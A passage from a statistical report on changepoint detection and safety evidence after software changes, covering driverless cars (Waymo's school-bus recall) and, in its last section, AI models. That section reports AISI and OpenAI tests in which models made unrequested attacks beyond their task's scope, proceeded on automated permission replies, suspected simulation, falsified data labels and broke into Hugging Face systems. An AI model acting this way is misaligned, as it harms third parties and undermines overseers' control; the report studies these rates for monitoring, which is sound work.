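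To get a range for the new rate, Saha and Ramdas calculate an interval for each date in the set, using the data between that date and the alarm, and take the union of these intervals. Each has to be a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however long data collection lasts, because collection stops when the alarm goes off. In the example, one date leaves a single gap of 100 hours. An ordinary 95% interval from that gap already runs from about 0.25 to 37 failures per 1,000 hours, which includes both the old rate and the new one.

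Saha and Ramdas warn that avoiding such a wide range by using only the data after the latest date in the set does not give valid coverage, because the data determine both where that stretch starts and where it ends. A 3/t bound calculated from the stretch does not have its usual meaning, even though the stretch probably contains only data from after the change.

The simulations mostly use continuous measurements instead of failures. In one test, the mean of a normal distribution rises by one standard deviation after a few hundred observations, and each method gives a set of possible dates for the change. With a target of 90%, the general method's set included the true date in about 94% of 500 runs and contained about 12 dates on average. A version that sets its limit by simulation included the true date in 91% of runs, with 9 or 10 dates in the set. The alarm came about 13 observations after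 the change. The time between two failures gives nearly as much information about a tripling of the failure rate as one of these measurements gives about the shift in the mean, so a comparable set would span roughly ten failures.

They also compared the simulation-based version with an earlier method of Wu's, which applies only to CUSUM and is valid only approximately.

| Result, for a target of 90% | Saha and Ramdas | Wu's method |
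|---|---|---|
| Coverage when the alarm followed the change | 90% to 92% | 77% to 84% |
| Average number of dates in the set | 23 to 35 | 27 to 40 |
| Coverage over all runs, change at observation 500 | 51% to 55% | 44% to 58% |

The last row shows why the condition matters. In about 40% of the runs with a late change, the detector had already raised a false alarm, so no set of dates could be right. An operator who reads "90% confidence" after an alarm also has to account for the chance that the alarm is false. A detector that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5% would give an overall guarantee of 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Such detectors usually take longer to react, and their delay can grow with the length of the record before the change.

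The 2025 method requires knowing the old distribution, or at least a clear separation between the possible old and new ones. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, remove this requirement. They assume only that the order of the observations carries no information within each period, before and after the change. For each candidate date, their method ranks every observation among those between it and the date, and accumulates evidence against the date if the ranks are not random. The method suits systems with plentiful, complicated data, but it is too weak for rare failures. In the version used in their experiments, each observation can multiply the evidence by at most 1.5, so excluding a date at 90% confidence takes at least six observations.

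### How iCPD uses its data twice

The interval method iCPD reuses data more directly. It builds the new prior from the data after each sampled change date, and the estimator then updates that prior with much of the same data. In the first scenario of Zhao and colleagues, where the probability of an event jumps from 0.3 to 0.7, the new prior carries as much weight as 165 to 322 observations, and the estimator adds the 186 observations since the estimated change date. At the alarm, the estimate therefore has the weight of 351 to 508 observations, although only 190 had occurred since the change.

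The new prior range is 0.23 wide. If 130 of the 186 observations were events, as assumed earlier, applying the same observations again narrows the interval to 0.15, a reduction of more than a third with no new data.

In this run, the narrower interval still contains the true value, but with fewer events, counting the same data twice can produce an interval that misses it. Suppose an operator builds a gamma prior from the six failures in 1,100 hours that raised the CUSUM alarm. The 90% interval for the rate is 2.4 to 9.6 per 1,000 hours. If the operator then updates that prior with the same data, the interval becomes 3.1 to 8.3. A true rate of 3 lies inside the first interval and outside the second. In large samples, counting every observation twice makes an interval labelled 95% contain the true value only about 83% of the time. Double counting would also halve the upper bound calculated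 from 5 million miles without a failure, which would appear to support a bound of 30 per 100 million miles instead of 60.

The simplest fix is to apply the new prior only to data that arrive after the alarm. The prior range can serve as the estimate for the period between the change and the alarm, which still gives the operator a retrospective correction, but a less precise one.

Another repair is to choose a prior for the new value without looking at the recent data, then apply those data once. With a prior range from 0 to 1 and a weight of 1 to 10 observations, the interval at the alarm would be 0.66 to 0.71. This is narrower than the interval that used the data twice, because an IPSP interval leaves out random variation in the data. Together, the 95% credible intervals for these priors span about 0.60 to 0.77, which better reflects what 186 observations support.

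The same paper contains the most complete repair. Before simplifying the problem, Zhao and colleagues write down the joint posterior for the old value, the new value and the date of the change. Averaging over the old value and the date gives a distribution for the new value that uses each observation once and includes the uncertainty about the date. Their objection to joint priors is weak here, because independent, fairly wide priors for the three quantities would require fewer unjustified assumptions than a prior built from the same data that are then used to update it.

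None of these repairs removes the bias that comes from estimating with data the alarm selected. For iCPD that bias is probably small, because its slow trigger lets 190 observations accumulate after the change. With a faster trigger, a larger share of the data would have been selected for being unusual. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) shows how a running detector can at least avoid testing an observation against an estimate that already includes it. To prevent this "double dipping", the detector estimates the new parameter from the observations since its statistic was last zero and adds the current observation only after testing it.

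### Resets that come too often

Resetting after a false alarm discards valid evidence, and frequent false alarms can keep the record too short to ever support a claim. Suppose a detector that counts near misses resets the accident record at each alarm. If its false alarms arrive at random, R miles apart on average, the record is longer than t miles for a fraction e^(−t/R) of the time. A bound of 3 accidents per 100 million miles requires 100 million miles without an accident. The record could therefore support this bound at most 37% of the time if false alarms averaged 100 million miles apart, and at most 90% of the time if they averaged a billion miles apart.

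As a rough rule, the exposure between false alarms should be ten times the exposure that the claim requires. This is easy to arrange with a CUSUM, because adding 2.3 to the threshold makes false alarms about ten times rarer. Raising the threshold does not reduce the resets that follow planned changes, however. If an operator modifies the fleet every 5 million miles and resets the estimate each time, the bound never falls below 60 per 100 million miles.

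A reset does less damage if the operator archives the old record and can restore it when an investigation finds that nothing changed. But investigations have to be equally thorough for good and bad records, or the operator will tend to restore the good ones and leave the bad ones in the archive.

### Resets chosen by an interested party

The person who decides on a reset often benefits from it. A developer whose system has just had several failures may say that the fault is fixed and ask the regulator to disregard those failures. The fix may work, but chance alone can make a useless fix look effective.

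Regression to the mean can make a useless repair look effective. Suppose the earlier CUSUM raises a false alarm while the true rate is still 1 failure per 1,000 hours, and the developer responds with a repair that does nothing. The estimate before the repair is at least 1.82 failures per 1,000 hours, because no alarm is possible below that. Afterwards the system fails at its usual rate of 1, so the repair appears to have cut the failure rate by at least 45%. If the alarm came after six failures in 1,100 hours, the apparent reduction is 82%.

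Mathematical guarantees for change detection often don't cover changes caused by repairs. Alami and colleagues (2023), for example, assume that the change points do not depend on what the algorithm has observed or done. Repairs break this assumption because engineers make them in response to failures.

Developers can also gain from resets by choosing when to report. Suppose a developer claims a fix after every failure and restarts the clock, but the true failure rate never changes. A 95% bound calculated from the latest failure-free stretch falls below the true rate only if that stretch lasts more than three times the average gap between failures, which happens after 5% of failures. Over 20 failures, the chance of at least one such stretch is 64%. A developer who publishes only at the best moment will therefore probably claim a rate that the system does not meet. The full record of 20 failures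 would show that the claimed rate is too low.

A regulator can demand stronger proof of improvement than of deterioration. An upper bound on the failure rate that averages over the possibilities that the rate changed and that it didn't already has some of this asymmetry. Suppose a system fails 10 times in 100 million miles, is repaired, and then runs 50 million miles without a failure. All 150 million miles count towards the estimate if the repair changed nothing, but only the last 50 million count if it changed the rate.

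| Probability that the repair changed the rate | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3 |
| 50% | 10.4 |
| 90% | 8.0 |
| 95% | 7.2 |
| 100% | 6.0 |

A 50% probability that the repair worked produced only about a sixth of the possible reduction. In the fleet with the clean record, a 50% probability of a change produced three-quarters of the possible increase. The developer therefore needs strong evidence that the repair worked to get most of the benefit, while a moderate suspicion of a change can remove most of the confidence in a clean record.

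A regulator can also set the two standards by weighing the harm from each kind of error. If overlooking a dangerous system does 19 times as much harm as restricting a safe one, the regulator minimizes expected harm by restricting the system once the probability of a deterioration passes 5%, and crediting an improvement only once its probability passes 95%.

An asymmetric estimator, which resets upwards on weak evidence and downwards only on strong evidence, will overstate the failure rate on average, so it is a poor basis for predicting the number of accidents. It can also discourage repairs if a developer loses a good record by making one and has to wait tens of millions of miles for any credit. A regulator can limit both problems by using the asymmetric bound only for decisions about permission to operate and publishing an ordinary estimate beside it. The regulator should also agree the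 rules for resets before failures occur, because once a bad result is known, almost any choice of starting date would serve someone's interests.

### Averaging, holding back data and correcting for selection

Averaging over possible change dates deals with both selection and double use of the data. The posterior already includes all the data, including the quiet periods before the cluster, so learning that an alarm went off doesn't change it. In the six-failure example, an operator who expected a change once in 10,000 hours had an 81% probability of a rise to 3 failures per 1,000 hours. That operator's estimate is 0.81 × 3 + 0.19 × 1 = 2.6 failures per 1,000 hours, compared with 5.5 from the selected run. For an operator who expected a change once in 100,000 hours, the probability was 27% and the estimate is 1.5. The two estimates differ only because the operators expected changes at different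 rates, and the data can rarely show which rate is right.

Holding back data requires no such prior. If the operator counts only failures after the alarm, they are independent of the ones that triggered it, and the ordinary bounds are valid again as long as the rate does not change again. However, this requires more exposure at a rate that may have risen. With a true rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, collecting another six failures would take about 2,000 hours and give a 90% interval of 1.3 to 5.3. Waiting for more failures is reasonable for failed web requests but not for accidents.

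An operator can avoid the wait by splitting the data in advance. If failures follow a Poisson process, tossing a coin for each one divides the record into two independent records. The detector uses one, and the assessor estimates the rate from the other and doubles it to account for the missing half. But the detector then receives only half the failures and takes nearly twice as long to react. It is hard to justify withholding half of the serious failures from the detector to get a cleaner estimate later.

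Methods that correct for selection keep all the data but calculate how an unchanged system would behave in the cases where the analyst found a change. *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2023) builds a valid test by generating altered versions of the data and rerunning the detection method on each. Carrington and Fearnhead show that a few altered versions are enough to find noticeably more real changes than an earlier method. Their tests cover changes in an average, and they later added changes in variance. But these tests apply to records of fixed length, and Saha and Ramdas point out that methods for finished records lose their validity when an alarm determines how long the record is.

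For a running system, averaging gives the most useful estimate at the moment of the alarm, provided the operator also reports how much the estimate depends on the expected frequency of changes. A claim that the system is safe again needs data from after the alarm, because those failures and failure-free hours did not influence the decision to reset. If the failures are too serious to wait for, the operator can collect the data in a simulator, on a test track or in restricted service, but must then show that the failure rate there also applies to normal operation.

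## Driverless cars and the effect of a software release

The operator of a driverless fleet replaces the software in every car several times a year and knows the date of each release. If the operator discards earlier data at each release, no version stays on the road long enough to support a claim about deaths. If the operator keeps all the data, millions of miles driven by older versions can hide a fault in the newest one. The better choice depends on how often the event being measured occurs and on what the release changed.

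### Failure-free miles for a claim about deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. US traffic in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/t rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

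Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They assume an assessor who believes, with a stated probability, that the cars are already 100 times safer than human drivers. The last column of the table shows the result of applying their theorem to a record with one death.

| Assessor's starting point | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
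|---|---|---|
| No prior belief (classical method) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% belief in the goal | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 10% belief in the goal | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

One death adds 160 million miles to the classical requirement, but about 1.5 billion to the requirement for the assessor with the 90% belief. That assessor must also state the lowest death rate any car could achieve, which Zhao and colleagues set at one per 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the worst-case prior has the 90% probability at this floor, where deaths are almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the belief that had shortened the test. Raising the floor to one per 10¹² miles cuts the requirement from 1.56 to 0.92 billion miles. An assessor who expects some deaths therefore has to justify the floor as carefully as the 90% belief.

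Zhao and colleagues also compare the miles each method requires to support a claim that the death rate is 20% below the human rate, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, after 43 deaths. They give 4.97 billion miles for the classical method and 78.9 billion for their conservative method. But 43 deaths in 4.97 billion miles give a 95% upper bound of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about the human rate. The classical method requires about 6.4 billion miles to support the claim, so the conservative method requires about 12 times as many miles rather than 16 times.

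### How far a new version has to drive

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which satisfies the assessor with the 90% belief. The developer then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs to drive about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed when it had no record.

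Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor holds the 90% belief only about the old version and has a weaker belief about the new one. By their formula, the old record reduces the miles needed only if the assessor is more than about 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old. Below that level, an assessor who could justify the 90% belief directly for the new version would reach the target sooner by starting again without the old record.

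Driving these distances can take much longer than the time between releases. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists driverless releases dated 20 August and 5 November 2025, 11 weeks apart. In the first half of 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove about 3.6 million miles a week in its four longest-served cities. At that pace, its cars would drive about 39 million miles in 11 weeks. The 19 million miles would take about five weeks, the 170 million nearly a year, and the 275 million for a full restart about a year and a half.

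Developers have one serious argument for still treating the death rate as constant when the driving software changes. Many driverless cars have a separate safety system that can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. It can be simple enough for engineers to verify without relying on machine learning. If this system prevents most of the deaths that errors in the driving software would otherwise cause, a new version of that software may barely change the overall rate. Zhao and colleagues accept this argument only as a first approximation, because a new version also changes which errors the safety system has to catch.

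### What the pooled fleet record shows

Waymo has the largest public record of driverless operation. Two editions of its safety page give its total miles without a human driver, in millions.

| Area | Waymo, to December 2025 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | Not included | 8.6 |
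| Total | 170.7 | 271.3 |

The total is almost as large as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if the record has no deaths and the system stays the same.

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. In its previous update, which covered 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) also reported 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. All these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 actual crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

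Waymo's crash figures pool every software version. The release notes for the data (Waymo, 2025) describe files of crashes, miles by location, and comparisons with human benchmarks, but no file of miles by software version. The combined comparison, which weights each city by mileage, is a fair summary of past performance, but it describes the current software only if the crash rate stayed the same across versions.

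Pooling data across software versions can hide a large increase in the latest version's crash rate. Suppose the latest version had driven 39 million of the 271 million miles and had twice the injury-crash rate of the earlier versions. The pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%, while the reduction for the latest version alone would be 64%.

Pooling is also unnecessary for injury crashes. At the average rate, about 27 would occur in 39 million miles. An analyst who discarded all data from before the release could still say, with 95% confidence, that the new version had between 73% and 88% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Injury estimates can therefore restart at each release, but death estimates can't, because 39 million miles without a death support an upper bound of 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is seven times the human rate.

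Pooling cities can also hide differences, because an overall reduction in crashes need not hold in each city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in four cities. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. The Austin result is weak evidence, because the fleet had driven little there by 2024. The Austin total was still only 3.22 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz.

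The data also come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The US government amended its crash-reporting rules in June 2025, so a comparison across that date may partly reflect a change in what companies had to report.

### How a small change made cars pass school buses

US drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. In its recall report, the company traced this behaviour to the software release of 20 August.

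Waymo's software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Neither part would have looked dangerous if reviewed alone, because the old feature had not caused this behaviour before, according to Waymo, and the new prediction method had no direct connection with school buses.

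The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Through its monitoring, Waymo later identified an event on 22 September as the first known case. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix, which it installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. In the roughly nine weeks between broad deployment and complete repair, Waymo's cars received 12 citations that the company attributes to the fault. None of the events caused a collision, so a detector that counted only crashes would have missed the fault.

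The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had opened its own investigation on 17 October, based on video of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA reasoned at the time from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

### Austin before and after the fix

Austin has the most useful count because its school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. They occurred between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

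The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets in all by 9 March 2026, so six came after the fix. The individual reports also add up to six. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* describes a violation on 1 December, and Particle's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists others on 11, 12 and 19 December. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, adds two more on 12 and 14 January.

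The mileage for these exact periods is not public, so it is estimated in the table from the Austin totals for June 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, assuming that the cars covered the same distance each day within each half-year.

| | Before the fix was complete | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 19 August to 17 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 to 9 March 2026 |
| Violations | 19 | 6 |
| Estimated miles | 3.7 million | 5.7 million |
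| Violations per million miles | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 95% interval | 3.1 to 8.0 | 0.4 to 2.3 |

The estimated rate fell by 79%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 93%. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the estimated size depends on two choices.

The estimated fall depends on where the record is divided. The district complained that five violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which said that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix then, so some of the cars involved may have had the old software. If the later period starts on 5 November instead, the estimated fall shrinks to 60%, with an interval from 5% to 83%. Knowing which software each car had would show whether each violation came before or after that car's update.

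The other choice is the unit of exposure. Cars can pass a stopped school bus only when buses are running, and the later period includes Thanksgiving and the winter break. If these took up three weeks, both periods had about 13 school weeks, and violations fell by 68% (interval 18% to 90%), from 1.5 to 0.5 a week. Counting school weeks adjusts for the holidays, which mileage does not, but it leaves out the growth of the fleet.

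The remaining violations may have had other causes. Waymo ties only 12 citations to the August fault, so at least 7 of Austin's first 19 violations had some other explanation. Seven violations in 3.7 million miles is a rate of 1.9 per million, and the later rate of 1.1 is not significantly lower. The fix could therefore have removed the August fault completely without affecting the other causes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which also suggests an older problem.

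The NTSB's account of 12 January describes one such cause. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car's software had detected that it might have to wait, so an analyst who blamed this violation on the new version alone would miss the remote assistant's role.

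### The missing count of bus encounters

The best measure of exposure would be the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. The only public figure is a loose one, "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, from a statement by Waymo's safety chief in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. About a tenth of Waymo's driving in late 2025 was in Austin. If Austin also had a tenth of the encounters, and "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, the cars there illegally passed the bus in 1 in 140 to 1 in 600 encounters before the fix.

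This range is too wide to test Waymo's claim, reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that the updated cars do better than human drivers around school buses. The human rate is just as uncertain. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August 2025. Waymo's 19 citations were about 0.28% of that total. Its cars therefore did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.28% of the traffic that met a stopped bus, and no public source gives that share.

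The missing exposure data also makes NHTSA's latest finding hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

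The finding that most incidents came after the fix does not show that the rate rose, because Waymo's fleet also drove more miles after it. The fleet drove about 37 million miles from mid-August to 17 November 2025, and about 110 million from then to the end of June 2026. If the incidents span those dates, an unchanged rate would put about three-quarters of them after the fix. Most would still come after it if the rate had fallen by almost two-thirds. The investigation itself may also have led people to report incidents that they would previously have ignored. Still, the finding shows that the recall did not end the problem. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

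### What the US regulator asks for after a fix

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. In its report, Waymo describes the defect, cause and remedy, and says the fix followed "successful validation". It does not give the number of bus encounters, the violation rate before the fix or the rate it expected afterwards.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers every relevant change to Waymo's system since March 2020 and any that the company might introduce in the following 120 days. For each change, Waymo has to give the date, the reason and the versions before and after. The request cites a federal law, 49 U.S.C. § 30166, that empowers the agency to investigate and to demand reports. A company that does not respond promptly and fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

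The agency also asked which software version each car was running at the time of each incident, and how many stopped school buses each car had ever encountered. These answers still would not give a violation rate for each version, because each car's encounters would be a single total across all the software it had ever used. To calculate the rates, the agency would need the encounters by date or by version.

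The request is for Waymo's own "measures, metrics and criteria", and it sets neither a failure rate that the repaired software must achieve nor a level of confidence. The new inquiry will assess whether the remedy was adequate, which leaves room for judgement, but neither side has a numerical target in advance.

A statistical test would be practical here. If the requirement were fewer than one violation per 1,000 encounters, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the fleet met it. A fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week could collect that evidence within weeks of a release, even if many of the buses were not stopped for children.

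### How much of the record a release should restart

Salako and colleagues object that discarding all earlier evidence after any change is too harsh, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They concede that it sometimes does, and that bug fixes can introduce new bugs. Waymo's August release supports both points. It raised the rate of one kind of violation, but there is no sign that it made the cars worse at everything else. A full restart would have thrown away sound evidence about other kinds of driving.

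A formula that Salako and colleagues use for stress testing helps to divide the evidence. If situation i makes up a share tᵢ of all the demands on the system, and the system fails in it with probability qᵢ, the overall failure probability is

q = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ

A release may change only a few of the qᵢ. Suppose that stopped buses make up 1 in 10,000 demands, that the cars fail in 1 in 100,000 demands overall, and that a release raises the failure probability at stopped buses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A detector that monitors the overall failure rate would have to detect a 9% rise, while one that monitors only encounters with stopped buses would have to detect a tenfold rise.

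The same formula shows how testing before a release can help. A developer can make difficult situations more common in the test than on the road, provided that each situation is realistic. The failure probability is then at least as high in the test as on the road, so an upper bound from the test also holds on the road. This reasoning depends on the developer knowing which situations are difficult for the new version. Before August, for example, the developer may have thought that the software already handled stopped school buses well.

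For the same reason, an operator cannot reset its safety evidence only for the parts that a release was meant to change. The August release altered predictions, and the failure appeared at school buses. Two later recalls also concerned narrow situations, and total miles are a poor measure of exposure to either hazard. In May 2026, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. In June, NHTSA published a recall of cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy.

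A release should therefore restart the count for every behaviour common enough to measure again within weeks, including violations around buses, hard braking and injury crashes. This applies whether or not the developer intended to change the behaviour. The operator needs to record encounters by situation and software version to restart these counts. For deaths, miles driven on earlier versions still have to count in part, because no single release will accumulate enough miles to replace them. How much they count depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse.

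## AI models and agents whose failure rates move with version and use

AI developers replace their models about as often as Waymo replaces its driving software, and people soon give each new version new kinds of work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also act as an agent and carry out long tasks with software tools, on 3 September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the start of December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A failure rate measured in September could therefore be out of date within three months. Developers have one advantage over car makers, because they can run the old and new versions on the same simulated tasks as often as their budgets allow.

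### A rise from 6.3% to 29.2%

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks on targets outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity, were off.

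Suppose that a monitor watches a stream of these runs while the model changes from Sol to Astra. For yes-or-no outcomes, the information rate after a change from p0 to p1 is

I = p1 ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

With p0 = 0.063 and p1 = 0.292, this is 0.25 nats per run (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). A run with an attack adds 1.53 to the CUSUM, and a run without one subtracts 0.28. At a threshold of ln(1000), or 6.9, the alarm comes after about 28 runs, eight of them with an attack. This threshold guarantees an average of at least 1,000 runs between false alarms, but the actual average is about 12,000. An operator who needs only 1,000 runs between false alarms could lower the threshold to about 4.4 and detect the change in about 17 runs.

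The calculation treats both rates as known. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs, but the percentages would fit 48 runs of each model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With so few runs, the 95% intervals would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. Astra's rate would still be clearly higher, but it could be anywhere from 1.4 to 15 times Sol's.

The percentages also count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Astra is much more capable than Sol. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's test on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra reached its goal in every completed run and Sol in none. Some of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack.

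### What the simulation leaves unknown about normal use

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a pre-release test by AISI in which the model had a difficult security problem, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. When AISI edited the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). This thirtyfold drop was larger than the effect of the change of version, which raised the rate less than fivefold.

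Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the rate is weak evidence of how it would act on real systems. AISI adds that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their scope.

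The absence of a human user also matters, because a real user might have said no when Astra asked for permission to act. Astra often asked, and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. In some runs it went ahead even when it had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

In 122 cyber test runs on the live internet, AISI found 10 in which an agent acted outside the scope of the test. One of the ten involved Sol, which had 35 runs, and the other nine involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43. Sol's rate was 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 15%, which is compatible with the simulated 6.3% but also with a rate many times lower.

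To estimate the rate in normal use from the simulated rate, an assessor also needs at least the share of tasks that resemble the test and the share of attacks that the safeguards miss. For example, if one task in 10,000 resembled the test and the safeguards missed 1% of attacks, a simulated rate of 29.2% would mean about 3 completed attacks in 10 million tasks. Both inputs are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the result by the same factor.

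### One pair of models, several rates

Astra failed less often than Sol in most of the other tests in OpenAI's system card. The table shows some of these tests alongside AISI's result. Most were deliberately difficult, and several ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: unrequested attacks in simulated security tasks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
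| OpenAI: attacks on planted targets outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: attempts to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Apollo Research: falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| OpenAI: unintended outcomes in office tasks | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI: severe flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The failure rates in the first two rows moved in opposite directions, though both concern attacks outside the scope of a hard security task. OpenAI built its test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. The test placed two extra targets near the assigned one and counted attacks on them. OpenAI says a zero rate on this test is limited evidence about other tasks.

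Methods for carrying old evidence over to a new version start from a belief that the new version is probably no worse. OpenAI's results would have supported giving that belief a high probability, but the belief would have been wrong for AISI's scenario. An assessor of models like these therefore has to state the belief separately for each kind of failure.

### Monitoring the error rate of a deployed model

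Once a model is in use, its operator can monitor the errors it makes on real work. Most of these monitors follow a line of work that began with *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021). A distribution shift is a change in the data that a model receives. Many shifts do no harm, so Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when the model's performance becomes substantially worse. It should also allow continuous checking without more false alarms. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate does not meet this second requirement, because an operator who repeats it on fresh data every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

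Their method computes an upper bound on the model's error rate from data collected before release, and a lower bound on its error rate in use. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, which allows continuous checking.

A simplified version, in which the earlier error rate is known, shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose a model got 5% of answers wrong before release and the operator tolerates up to 7%. The operator starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 0.15/0.07 = 2.14 after each error and by 0.85/0.93 = 0.914 after each correct answer, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. The average multiplier is 1 at an error rate of 7% and below 1 at lower rates, so by Ville's inequality the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 at those rates. If the error rate is 15% from the first day,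 the alarm comes after roughly 80 answers.

The score detects an increase in errors more slowly if the increase comes later. After 1,000 answers with 5% errors, the score has fallen to about e^(−47). If the error rate then rises to 15%, the score takes about 1,300 more answers to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this delay by keeping its sum at or above zero, but it has no lifetime limit on false alarms.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average risk since deployment, while controlling the probability of a false alarm. It has the same delay that made iCPD slow. If a model answers 10,000 questions with a 5% error rate, and the rate then rises to 15%, the average passes 7% only after another 2,500 questions.

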